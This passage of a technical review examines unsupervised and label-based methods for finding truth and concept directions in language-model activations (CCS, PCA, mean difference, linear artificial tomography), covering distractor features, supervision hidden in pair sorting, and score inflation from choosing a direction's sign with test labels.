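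A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid only approaches those values. The second theorem doesn't require outputs of exactly 0 or 1. For any probe and any yes-or-no property, there is a new probe that predicts the property perfectly and has the same loss as the original. This new probe keeps the original outputs wherever the original answer matches the property, and replaces each output with 1 minus itself everywhere else.

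In the example about cats, the outputs 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.1 and 0.7, and the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". The consistency term is 0.04 in both cases. The original confidence term would fall from 0.09 to 0.01, because it measures only how close the smaller output is to 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a corrected term, the square of the smallest of *p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. This is 0.01 in both cases, so the total loss stays at 0.05. For any truth probe, even one with wrong or uncertain outputs, some probe for dogs therefore has the same loss.

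Both theorems prove only that such probes exist. Farquhar and colleagues state that training might not find them and that a linear probe might not be able to express them. For example, a direction that only detects dogs gives both halves of a pair the same score, which violates consistency. The optimal dog probe has to respond to a combination of the dog and the final word, so a linear probe can imitate it only if the activations contain that combination. The theorems therefore defeat the argument that a low loss is in itself evidence of truth, but they leave open whether the properties a model actually encodes include many rivals to truth.

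A linear probe with 4,096 adjustable numbers can usually fit a few hundred training pairs in almost any way, whatever the activations encode. Roger found signs of this overfitting. On new questions, the CCS loss sometimes exceeded 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every statement. The probes often classified both statements in a pair as true, or both as false. They were still accurate at choosing between the two, because they usually gave the correct statement a higher probability than the incorrect one.

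In a reply below Roger's post, Burns said that the distinction between training and test data is not essential for an unsupervised method, since a researcher can always include the questions of interest in the training set. That is true, and accuracy was Burns's main concern. But including those questions makes a low training loss even less informative, because a flexible probe can reach a low loss without finding anything that holds for other questions.

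### Adding random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training finds other properties by adding some to the prompts. They ran Chinchilla, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL on IMDB, BoolQ and DBpedia, and fitted each probe from 50 random starting points.

In the first experiment, a random half of the prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed", with the same word on both prompts in a pair. With Chinchilla on IMDB, every unsupervised method predicted sentiment no better than chance. PCA and k-means instead predicted the random word well, and many CCS runs predicted it perfectly. On DBpedia, the right topic remained the most prominent property, so PCA and k-means still found it, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the word. T5-11B's results on IMDB and BoolQ were similar to Chinchilla's, but with lower accuracies. T5-FLAN-XXL was less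 affected by the words, although some CCS runs still predicted them.

It may seem odd that a word shared by both halves can affect a method that looks for differences between them. Laurito and colleagues explain that a model may encode combinations of properties, here the combination of the random word and the answer. Suppose that, along some direction, the answers "positive" and "negative" score +3 and −3 when "Banana" follows, but only +1 and −1 when "Shed" follows. The average "positive" half scores +2 and the average "negative" half −2. Subtracting these averages leaves the following:

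| Final word | "positive" half | "negative" half |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 |

The two halves of each pair now have opposite scores, as they would for a real property of the review, and the sign depends only on the random word. The subtraction removed the average effect of the answer but not its interaction with the word.

Clustering can remove this effect too. Laurito and colleagues average the two halves of each pair, which cancels truth, and group the pairs by what remains. If this grouping separates the "Banana" pairs from the "Shed" pairs, subtracting the averages within each group leaves zeros throughout the table. They repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B and random words from a text corpus. CCS predicted sentiment with 53 percent accuracy under the ordinary subtraction and 77 percent with clustering. For PCA, the figures were 51 and 81 percent. The effect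 of random words is therefore easy to reproduce and can be at least partly fixed without labels.

In the second experiment, each prompt stated Alice's opinion of the review, and the probes for Chinchilla predicted that opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt encouraged this by calling Alice an expert whose answers everyone copies and then asking what the model thought. Stating the opinion once was enough to produce the effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but T5-FLAN-XXL needed several repetitions. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not track an opinion at all. Each prompt contains Alice's "positive" or "negative" and then the answer's, so a probe that detected whether the two words match would produce the same results.

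Laurito and colleagues found a weaker effect. With Mistral-7B, CCS predicted sentiment with only 56 percent accuracy when Alice's opinion was present, but few of the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead. PCA reached 68 percent. In the other five models, Alice's opinion often interfered, though less than in the original experiment.

In the third experiment, Farquhar and colleagues removed the repeated word and gave the model three worked examples in which Alice chose between two topics for a text. In the modified version, Alice chose the wrong topic whenever the text was about a company, and the prompt gave her dislike of capitalism as the reason. They then used the probes to classify new texts for which Alice had not yet given an answer, half of which were about companies.

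With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs predicted Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly predicted the correct topic. With T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy stayed high throughout. With T5-11B, the CCS probes seemed to have learned mainly whether a text was about a company, whether or not the prompt included Alice's views. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the Chinchilla result in three other models. The result that most resembles a model simulating someone else's beliefs therefore comes from one method in one model, whereas there is strong evidence that cruder features can distract the probes.

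### The pull towards high variance

Burns and colleagues introduced the confidence term to rule out a probe that outputs 0.5 for every input. Schouten and Bloem tested whether the term had any other effect. On the five datasets where CCS had worked well with Llama-2-7b, they removed each term of the loss in turn and averaged the accuracy over repeated fits.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
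|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Locations of cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDB reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The consistency term, which gives contrast-consistent search its name, turned out to be the less important of the two. Schouten and Bloem then blocked the 0.5 solution in other ways, by fixing the length of the direction and excluding directions along which the activations do not vary. Consistency alone still only reached accuracies between 58 and 77 percent.

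Their explanation starts from directions along which activations vary very little. All scores there are close to zero, so all probabilities are close to 0.5 and each pair adds up to about 1. Such a direction is consistent only because its scores barely vary. The confidence term penalises these directions, since a direction of fixed length can produce extreme probabilities only if the activations spread out along it. In practice, this term pulls the probe towards the top principal components. On IMDB, directions fitted with the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first component (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Directions fitted with consistency alone had almost no similarity to the top components, and ordinary CCS lay in between.

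This pull helps when truth is the most prominent contrast in the pairs and hurts when something else is. Schouten and Bloem therefore argue that a method should look for relative consistency, meaning that the scores of the two halves should cancel more than their size would lead one to expect. If *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ are the scores of the two halves along a direction, their main version compares the square of the sum with the separate squares:

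(*s*⁺ + *s*⁻)² − (*s*⁺)² − (*s*⁻)² = 2*s*⁺*s*⁻

It adds this up over all pairs and selects the direction with the most negative total, so that the halves fall on opposite sides of zero. Finding that direction is an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation with an exact solution. The calculation needs no random starting point and returns a complete ranking of directions rather than a single one.

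PCA on the differences maximises (*s*⁺ − *s*⁻)² instead, and large scores can mislead it. In the following example, direction A separates the halves perfectly, and direction B gives both the same sign. (The other half of the pairs have the same scores with the signs reversed.)

| Direction | *s*⁺ | *s*⁻ | PCA: (*s*⁺ − *s*⁻)² | Eigenvalue method: 2*s*⁺*s*⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | 16 | −8 |
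| B | 8 | 3 | 25 | 48 |

PCA prefers B because 25 is more than 16. The eigenvalue method prefers A because −8 is less than 48.

Something similar seems to happen in Llama-2-7b, which limits Emmons's argument. PCA came within about a point of CCS on the five easy datasets when Schouten and Bloem took activations at the answer itself, but it failed on three of the five when they took activations at the full stop after the answer.

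| Dataset, at the full stop | CCS (median run) | PCA | Eigenvalue method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92% | 56% | 93% |
| Locations of cities | 98% | 51% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 93% |

In each case, a lower principal component did separate true from false. It was the fourth for the comparisons, with 94 percent accuracy, and the second for the cities and the Amazon reviews, with 97 and 92 percent. A researcher could have used labels to pick these components and then reported that PCA also works at the full stop. Minimizing the CCS loss gave an equivalent direction without using labels to choose it, so the loss does contribute something when the largest difference is not the one of interest.

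The eigenvalue method only partly removes the preference for salient properties, because the product *s*⁺*s*⁻ grows with the size of the scores. A second version removes the effect of scale by dividing by the total variation along each direction, and it was about as accurate. Neither version can distinguish truth from another property that is equally consistent. On COPA, the top direction followed sentiment and the second followed plausibility.

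Even tidy data can contain several such properties. Schouten and Bloem took statements about which country a city is in and varied both the country and the presence of "not". The first direction separated true statements from false ones, the second separated them by whether they would be true without the "not", and the third by whether they contained a "not". The calculation ranked the three directions, but a person had to inspect the examples to identify what each one represented.

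### Competing properties in more natural data

Random words and a much-copied film expert are artificial, and ordinary data may rarely contain anything so prominent. Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to test milder, more natural competing features. In one set of experiments, the model saw a school mathematics problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the probes had to identify the correct one. The researchers marked one solution, chosen at random, in one of three ways.

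| What they added | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor's agreement with the solution's answer | more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | less than 5 points |
| A change to the past or future tense | less than 2 points |

So an irrelevant difference isn't always a serious problem. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's view does more damage than punctuation or tense because it is more salient to the model.

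They also used datasets in which two properties occur naturally. On PolitiFact statements, most methods followed political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method followed it. They found the same asymmetry in news site comments labeled for both toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked about explicitness, the answers from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. Testing only the questions about leaning and toxicity would have made the methods look reliable.

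Salience explains these results well, but the explanation is partly circular because Canavan and colleagues infer which property is more salient from which one the methods follow. Measuring how much of the variance in the activations each property accounts for would test it properly. Methods that prompt the model and probes trained on labelled easy questions often made the same mistakes as CCS and PCA, so a better loss might not be enough to prevent them.

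Ensembles of PCA probes were the exception on the PolitiFact statements. An ensemble adds up the weighted scores of many probes, in this case the first 128 or 256 principal components. Canavan and colleagues set the weights in two ways. One method adds the probes one at a time and gives each a weight of +1 or −1, whichever makes it agree with the running total on most of the training examples. The other method gives more weight to components that do well on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

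Adding many components could plausibly help, because political leaning may dominate the first component while correctness is spread over weaker ones. But the benefit did not extend to the news comments, and giving every probe in the ensemble equal variance worsened performance on the mathematics problems with a professor's opinion. The second way of setting the weights also uses labels. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge this and present it as a combination of supervised and unsupervised methods, which is sensible to try as long as the result isn't called unsupervised.

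### Would a few extra bits be enough?

A method may only need to narrow the search for truth to a short list of candidates. In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits* (2022), an essay that accompanied the CCS paper, Burns suggested that an advanced model would represent only a few truth-like features, including actual truth, and that a few additional bits would identify the right one. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, so three bits are enough to choose among eight candidates. If this is correct, CCS needs very little supervision after the fit, and that supervision is easy to state.

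Roger tested how short the list is by running CCS 20 times on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. The test used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. With UnifiedQA and all of the datasets combined, it was 92 percent for the first direction and 91 percent for the second. Combinations of good directions are often good too. If each of the 20 directions can be included or left out, there are over a million combinations, and choosing one takes 20 bits.

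Burns replied that the 20 directions may all sort statements in the same way, and that only differences in the sorting matter. An example from the discussion below the post supports this reply. It shows that directions at right angles can share information, although Roger describes them as using completely different information. If every true statement is at the point (1, 1, ..., 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1, ..., −1), each coordinate axis separates true from false perfectly. With 4,096 dimensions, there are 4,096 such axes, all at right angles to one another, and they give identical answers.

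Roger's other main result doesn't show whether there is one truth-like feature or several. Removing a single direction, the average activation of true statements minus that of false ones, reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50 percent. Burns took this as a sign that there is only one such feature. However, a commenter constructed data with two independent dimensions that each predict the label, and removing the mean difference left no good linear classifier there either.

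Comparing the answers of the 20 probes would be more informative, but only on questions that nobody has labelled. On standard datasets, high accuracy guarantees that the probes mostly agree. Two probes that are each 91 percent accurate must give the same answer to at least 82 percent of the questions, because each is wrong on only 9 percent. They could still differ widely on unlabelled questions.

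The number of orthogonal directions is therefore poor evidence against Burns's suggestion. The experiments with added opinions and political leaning are better evidence, because the competing properties in them sort the statements differently. These experiments show that other properties can compete with truth, but not how many do so in a typical model.

How hard the extra bits are to get depends less on their number than on their source. Even 20 would be easy to get if any labelled question could supply one, but a question only helps to choose between two candidates if they give different answers to it. Truth and informed human opinion differ only on questions that informed people get wrong, and human labels on those questions favour opinion over truth.

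A few labels are enough to choose between candidates that differ on questions people can answer, such as the topic of a text and Alice's view of it. The loss does not determine that choice. Of the 50 CCS runs on Chinchilla, nearly half predicted Alice's answers about companies, and the rest mostly got the topic right. Someone has to decide which runs to report and which end of each direction to call "true".

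## Directions from examples sorted in advance: probes, mean differences and PCA

Each contrast pair in CCS contains one true and one false statement by construction, so nobody has to know which is which. Few concepts other than truth come in such pairs. To find a direction for toxicity or for working code, researchers usually collect examples with and without the property. They then fit a logistic regression, subtract one group's average from the other's, or run PCA on the differences between paired positive and negative examples. The PCA result depends on labels if someone used them to form the pairs, though researchers often call this version unsupervised because PCA itself takes no labels.

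### Three directions from the same examples

Logistic regression is the standard supervised probe. It gives an activation *x* the probability *p* = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*) of being positive, where *w* is the direction, *b* is a constant and σ is the sigmoid. If the label *y* is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, the fit looks for the *w* and *b* that minimise the average of

−*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*).

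This penalty is largest for confident mistakes.

The mean difference is *v* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻, the average positive activation minus the average negative one. It needs no optimiser, but it is just as supervised. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) derives it from a regression that predicts activations from labels. The regression's slope is the covariance of activations and labels divided by the variance of the labels. If a share *q* of the examples is positive, the covariance is *q*(1 − *q*)(*μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻) and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so the slope is *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻.

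The PCA version takes the first component of the differences within pairs, as in the experiments on contrast pairs.

The three methods can give different directions even with unlimited data. Suppose a concept moves activations by 2 horizontally and 2 vertically, and everything else adds normally distributed noise with variance 4 horizontally and 1 vertically. For PCA, the examples are grouped into pairs, each with one positive and one negative example in random order.

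| Method | Direction | Accuracy with the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | (1, 4) | 87% |
| Mean difference | (1, 1) | 81% |
| PCA on differences | (2, 1) | 77% |

Logistic regression gives more weight to the vertical coordinate because it is less noisy. The mean difference doesn't account for the noise, and PCA gives more weight to the noisier coordinate because noise adds variance.

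With real activations, logistic regression can lose this advantage by fitting accidents of the training data. In *Aggregate and conquer* (since renamed *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*), Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) compared several methods for detecting made-up answers with Llama 3.1 8B. On question answering, logistic regression at a single layer reached 92.8 percent accuracy and a PCA method 77.3 percent. When they applied the same directions to more general examples of hallucination, PCA did better, with 80.1 percent against 71.0 percent for logistic regression. So a method that fits the labels less closely can transfer better, but that doesn't make it unsupervised.

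### How much sorting the pairs contributes

Let *t* be the direction of a concept, with length 1, and suppose that positive and negative examples differ by *a* along it. If every pair is in the order positive minus negative, its difference is

*d* = *at* + noise.

PCA first centres its inputs by subtracting their average, then finds the directions in which they vary most. The average of these differences is *at*, so centring removes the concept, which all the differences share, and leaves only the noise.

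Multiplying each difference by +1 or −1 at random solves this, because the average is then close to zero and centring removes almost nothing. The concept contributes +*a* to about half the differences and −*a* to the rest, which gives a variance of *a*² along *t*.

If the examples are unsorted and the pairs are drawn at random from a pool that is half positive, about half of the pairs contain two examples of the same class, and the concept cancels in their difference. The other pairs contribute +*a* or −*a*, so the variance along *t* is only *a*²/2.

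Suppose *a*² = 4 and the strongest noise has a variance of 3 along a direction perpendicular to *t*. For simplicity, there is no noise along *t*.

| How the pairs are formed | Variance along the concept | Variance of the strongest noise | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted, always positive minus negative | 0 | 3 | noise |
| Sorted, with random signs | 4 | 3 | concept |
| Drawn at random | 2 | 3 | noise |

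With random signs, PCA recovers the concept from sorted pairs but not from random pairs. Both cases use the same model, pool of examples and algorithm. They differ only in that someone used labels to put one example of each class in every sorted pair, so the supervision came from the sorting. The random signs hide which example is positive, but not that the two belong to different classes. In a balanced pool, the labels of two examples contain two bits of information, and knowing that the labels differ provides one of them.

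Sorting doesn't always change the result. If *a*² were above 6, random pairs would also recover the concept, and if it were below 3, sorted pairs would fail too. Sorting matters more when one class is rare. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026), a paper about matrices that filter activations by direction, gives the variance between two class averages in a pool as *pqa*², where *p* and *q* are the shares of the two classes. Differences between random members of the pool have twice that variance. With 90 percent positives and *a*² = 4, random pairs give 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.72, while sorted pairs still give 4.

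Subtracting one unrelated activation from another doubles the variance from the noise as well as the signal, so PCA on random pairs finds the same direction as ordinary PCA on the pool. Pairing helps only if the two examples have something in common. For instance, two programs written for the same task share a task description, and subtracting their activations cancels some of the description's effect. Matching programs by task doesn't require knowing which ones work.

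EasySteer, a toolkit by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), offers two versions of PCA for sorted pairs. One subtracts each pair's midpoint from both activations, leaving +*d*/2 and −*d*/2, where *d* is the positive-minus-negative difference. This works like giving the differences random signs, because the average is exactly zero and centring removes nothing. The other version runs PCA on the differences themselves. If the PCA routine centres its inputs, as most do, this removes the part of the concept that the pairs share. Both versions then use the positive and negative sets to choose the direction's sign.

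PCA on positive examples alone has a similar limitation. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts, fits PCA to centred activations from texts that all express a concept. Centring removes what these texts share, so the components describe how the texts differ from one another. The benchmark keeps the average positive activation separately as an offset. This approach requires no negative examples, but someone still has to decide which texts express the concept.

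### What researchers call unsupervised

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) classifies linear probes and the mean difference as supervised, and PCA and k-means as unsupervised. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), classifies probes and PCA the same way. This classification accurately describes the algorithms, but it leaves out how the researcher formed the pairs.

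Beaglehole and colleagues go further in an appendix headed "Unsupervised probes: PCA and Difference-in-means". The heading is wrong about the mean difference, which cannot be computed without knowing the classes. But below it they explain that PCA takes pairs of positive and negative examples, with random signs, and that the mean difference takes a positive and a negative set. They add that both methods are limited to concepts with binary labels, and elsewhere they group the PCA method with "the other supervised methods". The heading might still mislead a reader who copies it into a comparison table without checking the procedure.

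### Linear artificial tomography

The PCA method in that comparison is linear artificial tomography (LAT), which Zou and colleagues introduced. To find a direction for a concept such as truthfulness, they proceed as follows:

1. They put each text into a prompt that names the concept. For truthfulness, the prompt contains a question and an answer, and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is".
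2. They run the model and record the activation at the last token in each layer.
3. They divide the texts into pairs, usually between 5 and 128 of them, subtract one activation in each pair from the other, and normalise the differences.
4. They run PCA on the differences and keep the first component, which they call the reading vector.
5. They use labels to set its sign, then score new texts by projecting their activations onto it.

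By default, the pairs are random, so the fitting itself uses no labels. Zou and colleagues disclose that they use labels to choose the layer and the sign. To test LAT on TruthfulQA, they fitted directions to three small sets of other questions and answers. Averaged over three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, LAT chose the right answer to 57 to 61 percent of the questions, depending on the set. Ranking the answers by the model's probabilities gave 32 percent, and asking the model to rate their truthfulness gave 47 percent.

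Success with random pairs is better evidence of salience than success with sorted pairs, because the concept had to dominate with only half the variance. However, the prompt helps by naming the concept and asking the model to assess it, which probably increases *a*. LAT also beat the published CCS results on six tasks with DeBERTa, averaging 82 percent against 69 percent. But its prompts named the concept for each task, so the wording may explain as much of the gap as the fitting does.

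Zou and colleagues report two observations that fit the calculation. Pairs that differ more in the target concept usually give more consistent results, as expected if sorting raises the variance from *a*²/2 towards *a*². A small fraction of runs do much worse than average, which they attribute to samples in which the first component captures superficial features. With only a few examples and thousands of dimensions, this can happen by chance even if the concept would dominate in a larger sample.

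LAT uses a different procedure for what Zou and colleagues call functions, such as honesty. They run an ordinary text through the model twice, first with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and then with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. They subtract the activations and reverse the sign of every other difference. The instructions label which run in each pair is meant to be honest, so every pair is sorted, although Zou and colleagues call the procedure fully unsupervised because the texts have no labels for honesty. Labelling the runs this way takes no extra work, because the researcher wrote both instructions, but the resulting direction may represent the instruction rather than honest behaviour.

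For risk and probability, the sorting came from another language model, GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues asked it to write events with different levels of each, then formed pairs in which one event ranked higher than the other. After being fitted to 50 such pairs, LAT identified the riskier event in 90.7 percent of new pairs and the more probable one in 92.6 percent. These results don't show that PCA would have found risk in an unsorted collection of events.

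### Sorting programs by their test results

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) applied LAT to computer programs in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two sets of Python problems: HumanEval, which has short self-contained tasks, and BigCodeBench, whose tasks require outside libraries. For each task, they took the benchmark's reference solution and three programs that had failed the tests, all written by other language models. They then tested whether the direction could identify the correct program among the four.

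Labels entered the procedure in three places:

- **Pairs.** Each pair used for fitting joined a reference solution with an attempt that had failed its tests.
- **Sign.** The sign of each component came from its correlation with the correct and incorrect labels.
- **Layer.** Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues chose the layer with the highest accuracy on separate validation tasks.

They describe all of this, and they call the contrasted examples unlabeled because the prompt does not indicate which program is correct. The fit used only 15 tasks for HumanEval and 46 for BigCodeBench. On the remaining tasks, accuracy ranged from 41 to 61 percent on HumanEval and from 50 to 56 percent on BigCodeBench, against about 31 and 28 percent for random choice. All of these results were significantly better than those from the model's output probabilities or its stated confidence. Because the test tasks were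 not used in the fit, the results show that something distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones can be read from the activations.

The direction may not represent correctness. In both the fitting and the test data, the correct program was always the reference solution and the wrong ones were always written by language models. A direction that detected the style of a reference solution would therefore score well without any information about errors. The styles seem to differ a great deal on BigCodeBench. When Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, they got the correct one only 5 or 6 percent of the time, far less often than by guessing. The reference solutions were evidently much less predictable to the models than the failed attempts.

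In a second experiment, each model wrote ten programs for every task, so the correct and incorrect programs had the same author. The test was whether the direction ranked a correct program first. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues also tried directions fitted to two other datasets. One was MBPP+, a set of easier tasks, with reference solutions and failed attempts by GPT-4. The other was a synthetic set in which one language model wrote both the correct and the incorrect programs. The table gives BigCodeBench results averaged over the four models.

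| Source of the fitting pairs | Correct program chosen from four | Correct program ranked first among the model's own ten |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 53.0% | 3.5% |
| MBPP+ | 35.8% | 5.2% |
| Synthetic | 24.5% | 5.5% |
| None (random choice) | 27.5% | 4.6% |

The pairs from BigCodeBench gave by far the best direction when authorship matched correctness, but their direction did worse than random choice when it did not. The synthetic pairs, in which authorship could not help, show the opposite pattern, as one would expect if the BigCodeBench direction mostly tracked authorship. However, the models rarely solved these tasks, so the differences in the last column amount to a few tasks per model. On HumanEval, ranking with the HumanEval direction raised Qwen's success rate from 64.5 percent with random choice to 85.1 percent, but lowered OpenCoder's from 76.9 to 63.6 percent.

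### PCA against the mean difference

In a follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) used the same models and benchmarks but varied how they built the direction. They compared PCA with the mean difference, the last token with an average over the whole program, and several prompt wordings. The mean difference was generally better than PCA on both benchmarks, and this was the only comparison in which the better option never reversed. For directions fitted and tested on the same benchmark, the mean difference averaged 56.7 percent on BigCodeBench and 52.8 percent on HumanEval. The averages over both methods were 52 and 50 percent, which puts PCA roughly nine points behind the mean difference on BigCodeBench and five on HumanEval.

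Ribeiro and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. PCA keeps only the strongest variation among the differences, so it misses correctness if length or formatting varies more. The mean difference combines everything that differs on average between correct and incorrect programs into one direction. The order of subtraction could also matter. If the analysis code always subtracts the incorrect activation from the correct one and then centres the differences, it removes the average contrast that the mean difference keeps. Anyone repeating the comparison should check whether the code does this.

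For the same reason, higher accuracy doesn't show that a direction captures correctness alone. If reference solutions differ from failed attempts in both correctness and style, the mean difference includes both, and the style component raises accuracy on this test.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried to remove such differences by introducing a single fault into each reference solution, for example by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. They kept the altered programs that failed the tests and paired them with the originals. On BigCodeBench, a mean-difference direction fitted to these pairs reached 83.3 percent accuracy on new pairs of the same kind but 19.6 percent on the original task of choosing among four programs. On HumanEval, the figures were 71.6 and 47.6 percent. The low score on BigCodeBench was partly due to choosing a layer that suited the altered programs. Choosing the layer on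 benchmark tasks instead raised accuracy to 32.9 percent, still below the 56.7 percent obtained with the original pairs.

This fits the suspicion about authorship, since a reference solution with one changed symbol keeps its style. But Ribeiro and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the faulty programs without fixing the fault, which should have restored some of the difference in style, and accuracy on the original task stayed at 19.0 percent. That counts against the suspicion. Their explanation is that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different problem from judging an independent attempt. Under either explanation, two sets of pairs sorted by the same tests produced directions that behave very differently, so the label "correct" does not determine what the direction represents.

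### Choosing the concept is legitimate, up to a point

There is a good case for sorting examples in advance. Anyone who asks whether a model encodes code correctness has to define correctness, and test results are a reasonable way to do so. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) compares only supervised methods because, it argues, PCA and SAEs may find something interpretable but cannot be used to study a concept chosen in advance. By that standard, PCA on sorted pairs is a supervised method, since the pairs direct it at a chosen concept.

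Sorting the examples in advance does not undermine the claim that correctness is decodable. To test that claim, the researcher needs new labelled examples, preferably including some in which correctness no longer coincides with authorship or length. With such a test, it makes little difference whether the direction came from logistic regression, the mean difference or PCA.

Results from sorted pairs cannot support the stronger claim that correctness is a prominent distinction in the model itself and that PCA discovered it there. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues write that their findings "strongly indicate" that language models develop an internal representation of correctness, although they leave open whether it reflects the logic of the code or surface patterns. In the worked example, sorting the pairs recovers a concept that ranks below the noise in the unsorted pool, so a method can succeed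 with sorted pairs even if other properties are far more salient in the model.

The distinction also matters for questions that nobody can answer. Researchers can still pair examples at random, but a method that works only with sorted pairs requires someone who can already tell the two classes apart.

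## Deciding which end of a direction means true

A direction from CCS or PCA may separate true statements from false ones perfectly, but neither method determines which side is which. Even when nobody sorts the examples, someone has to make that choice, and researchers usually make it with the test set's labels. The choice takes only one bit of information, but it can make a useless direction look informative or hide the fact that a direction means "true" on one dataset and "false" on the next.

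### Why the fit leaves the sign open

Changing the sign of a CCS probe's direction and constant reverses the probe, because the sigmoid then turns every probability *p* into 1 − *p*. With the corrected confidence term from Farquhar and colleagues, the two versions always have the same loss. With the original term, their losses can differ slightly when the probabilities in a pair don't add up to 1, but that difference depends on how the scores are distributed and gives no principled reason to prefer the correct sign.

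PCA has the same problem because variance depends on squared distances from the average, which stay the same when every score changes sign. The eigenvalue method of Schouten and Bloem also has this problem because it uses the product of the two scores in a pair, which stays the same when both scores change sign.

Burns and colleagues score the predictions twice, taking each end of the direction as true in turn, and report the higher accuracy on each test set, which normally has 400 questions (200 for COPA). They say they do this for simplicity. Farquhar and colleagues call the step truth-disambiguation and apply it to PCA and k-means as well. Canavan and colleagues choose the sign with the higher AUROC, so they would reverse a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 to get 0.7. Linear artificial tomography also takes its sign from labels.

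Choosing a direction's sign by its accuracy on the same test questions makes accuracies below 50 percent impossible, so a reader can sometimes tell from the results whether a paper did this. Schouten and Bloem report a median of 47 percent for CCS on COPA at the full stop, and 41 percent for one of the lower principal components on the city statements, so they can't have chosen those signs this way.

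### How much the choice adds to a score

Consider a probe that guesses. On *n* questions, its accuracy varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. Taking the better sign turns every shortfall into an excess, so the expected score is 0.5 plus the average distance from 0.5. For a normal distribution, that distance is about 0.8 standard deviations, which gives

expected score ≈ 0.5 + 0.4/√*n*.

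Using labels to choose whichever end of a direction scores better raises the average accuracy of a guessing probe from 50 percent to 52 percent with 400 questions, and to about 59 percent with 20. The effect on AUROC depends on the size of the rarer class. A guessing probe has an expected AUROC of 0.52 with 200 true and 200 false statements, but 0.57 with 10 of one class and 390 of the other. This matters for tasks such as finding malicious code, where one class may be rare.

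Two points is a small gain compared with the 71.2 percent that CCS averaged, but the better-of-two rule can add much more to the accuracy of a random direction in activation space than to that of a guessing probe. A random direction is rarely at an exact right angle to truth, so it picks up some of the difference between true and false statements, with either sign. If the accuracies of random directions were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, they would average 50 percent. The better-of-two rule turns an accuracy of 20 percent into 80 percent, so the scores would be spread evenly from 50 to 100 percent and average 75. A larger test set does not reduce this effect, because a direction that points away from truth is consistently wrong.

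The size of the effect depends on how much of the difference between the halves of each pair is due to truth. If *s* is truth's share of the total variance in those differences, and the rest is normally distributed noise spread over many dimensions, random directions score on average

0.5 + arcsin(√*s*)/π,

with the angle in radians.

| Truth's share of the variance | Average score of random directions |
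|---|---|
| 1% | 53% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 85% |

In the evenly spread case, the share is one half. Roger's untrained probes averaged about 75 percent accuracy on some easy datasets, which fits this case, although other distributions of accuracies could have the same average. Roger created each probe by drawing a random direction of length 1, exactly as CCS creates its starting points.

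In the discussion below Roger's post, Burns took the result as a little more evidence that accurate directions can be salient. The calculation supports this, since random directions can reach 75 percent only if truth dominates the differences. Training that reaches 95 percent still adds something, as Burns argued, but on the same datasets a CCS accuracy of 75 percent would mean that the training had achieved nothing. (The 71.2 percent average can't be compared with this baseline, because it includes harder datasets on which random directions would probably do worse.)

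*CCS on compound sentences*, a post about experiments with Llama 2 and Llama 3, compares CCS with random probes on harder material. On answers to TruthfulQA questions with Llama 3 70B, CCS averaged 76 percent and random probes averaged 65 percent. Training therefore added about 10 points, whereas a comparison with 50 percent would suggest 26.

The safest way to compute a baseline is to repeat every choice made for the real result. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) score each of a model's dimensions by how well its sign separates the words for a concept from the rest of the vocabulary. They use whichever sign separates them better and report the best dimension. To estimate chance performance, they repeat this procedure with 100 random sets of words. The 95th percentile of the random sets' scores is 0.63 to 0.65, depending on the model, so a baseline of 0.5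 would have been much too low. Real concepts average 0.85 to 0.88.

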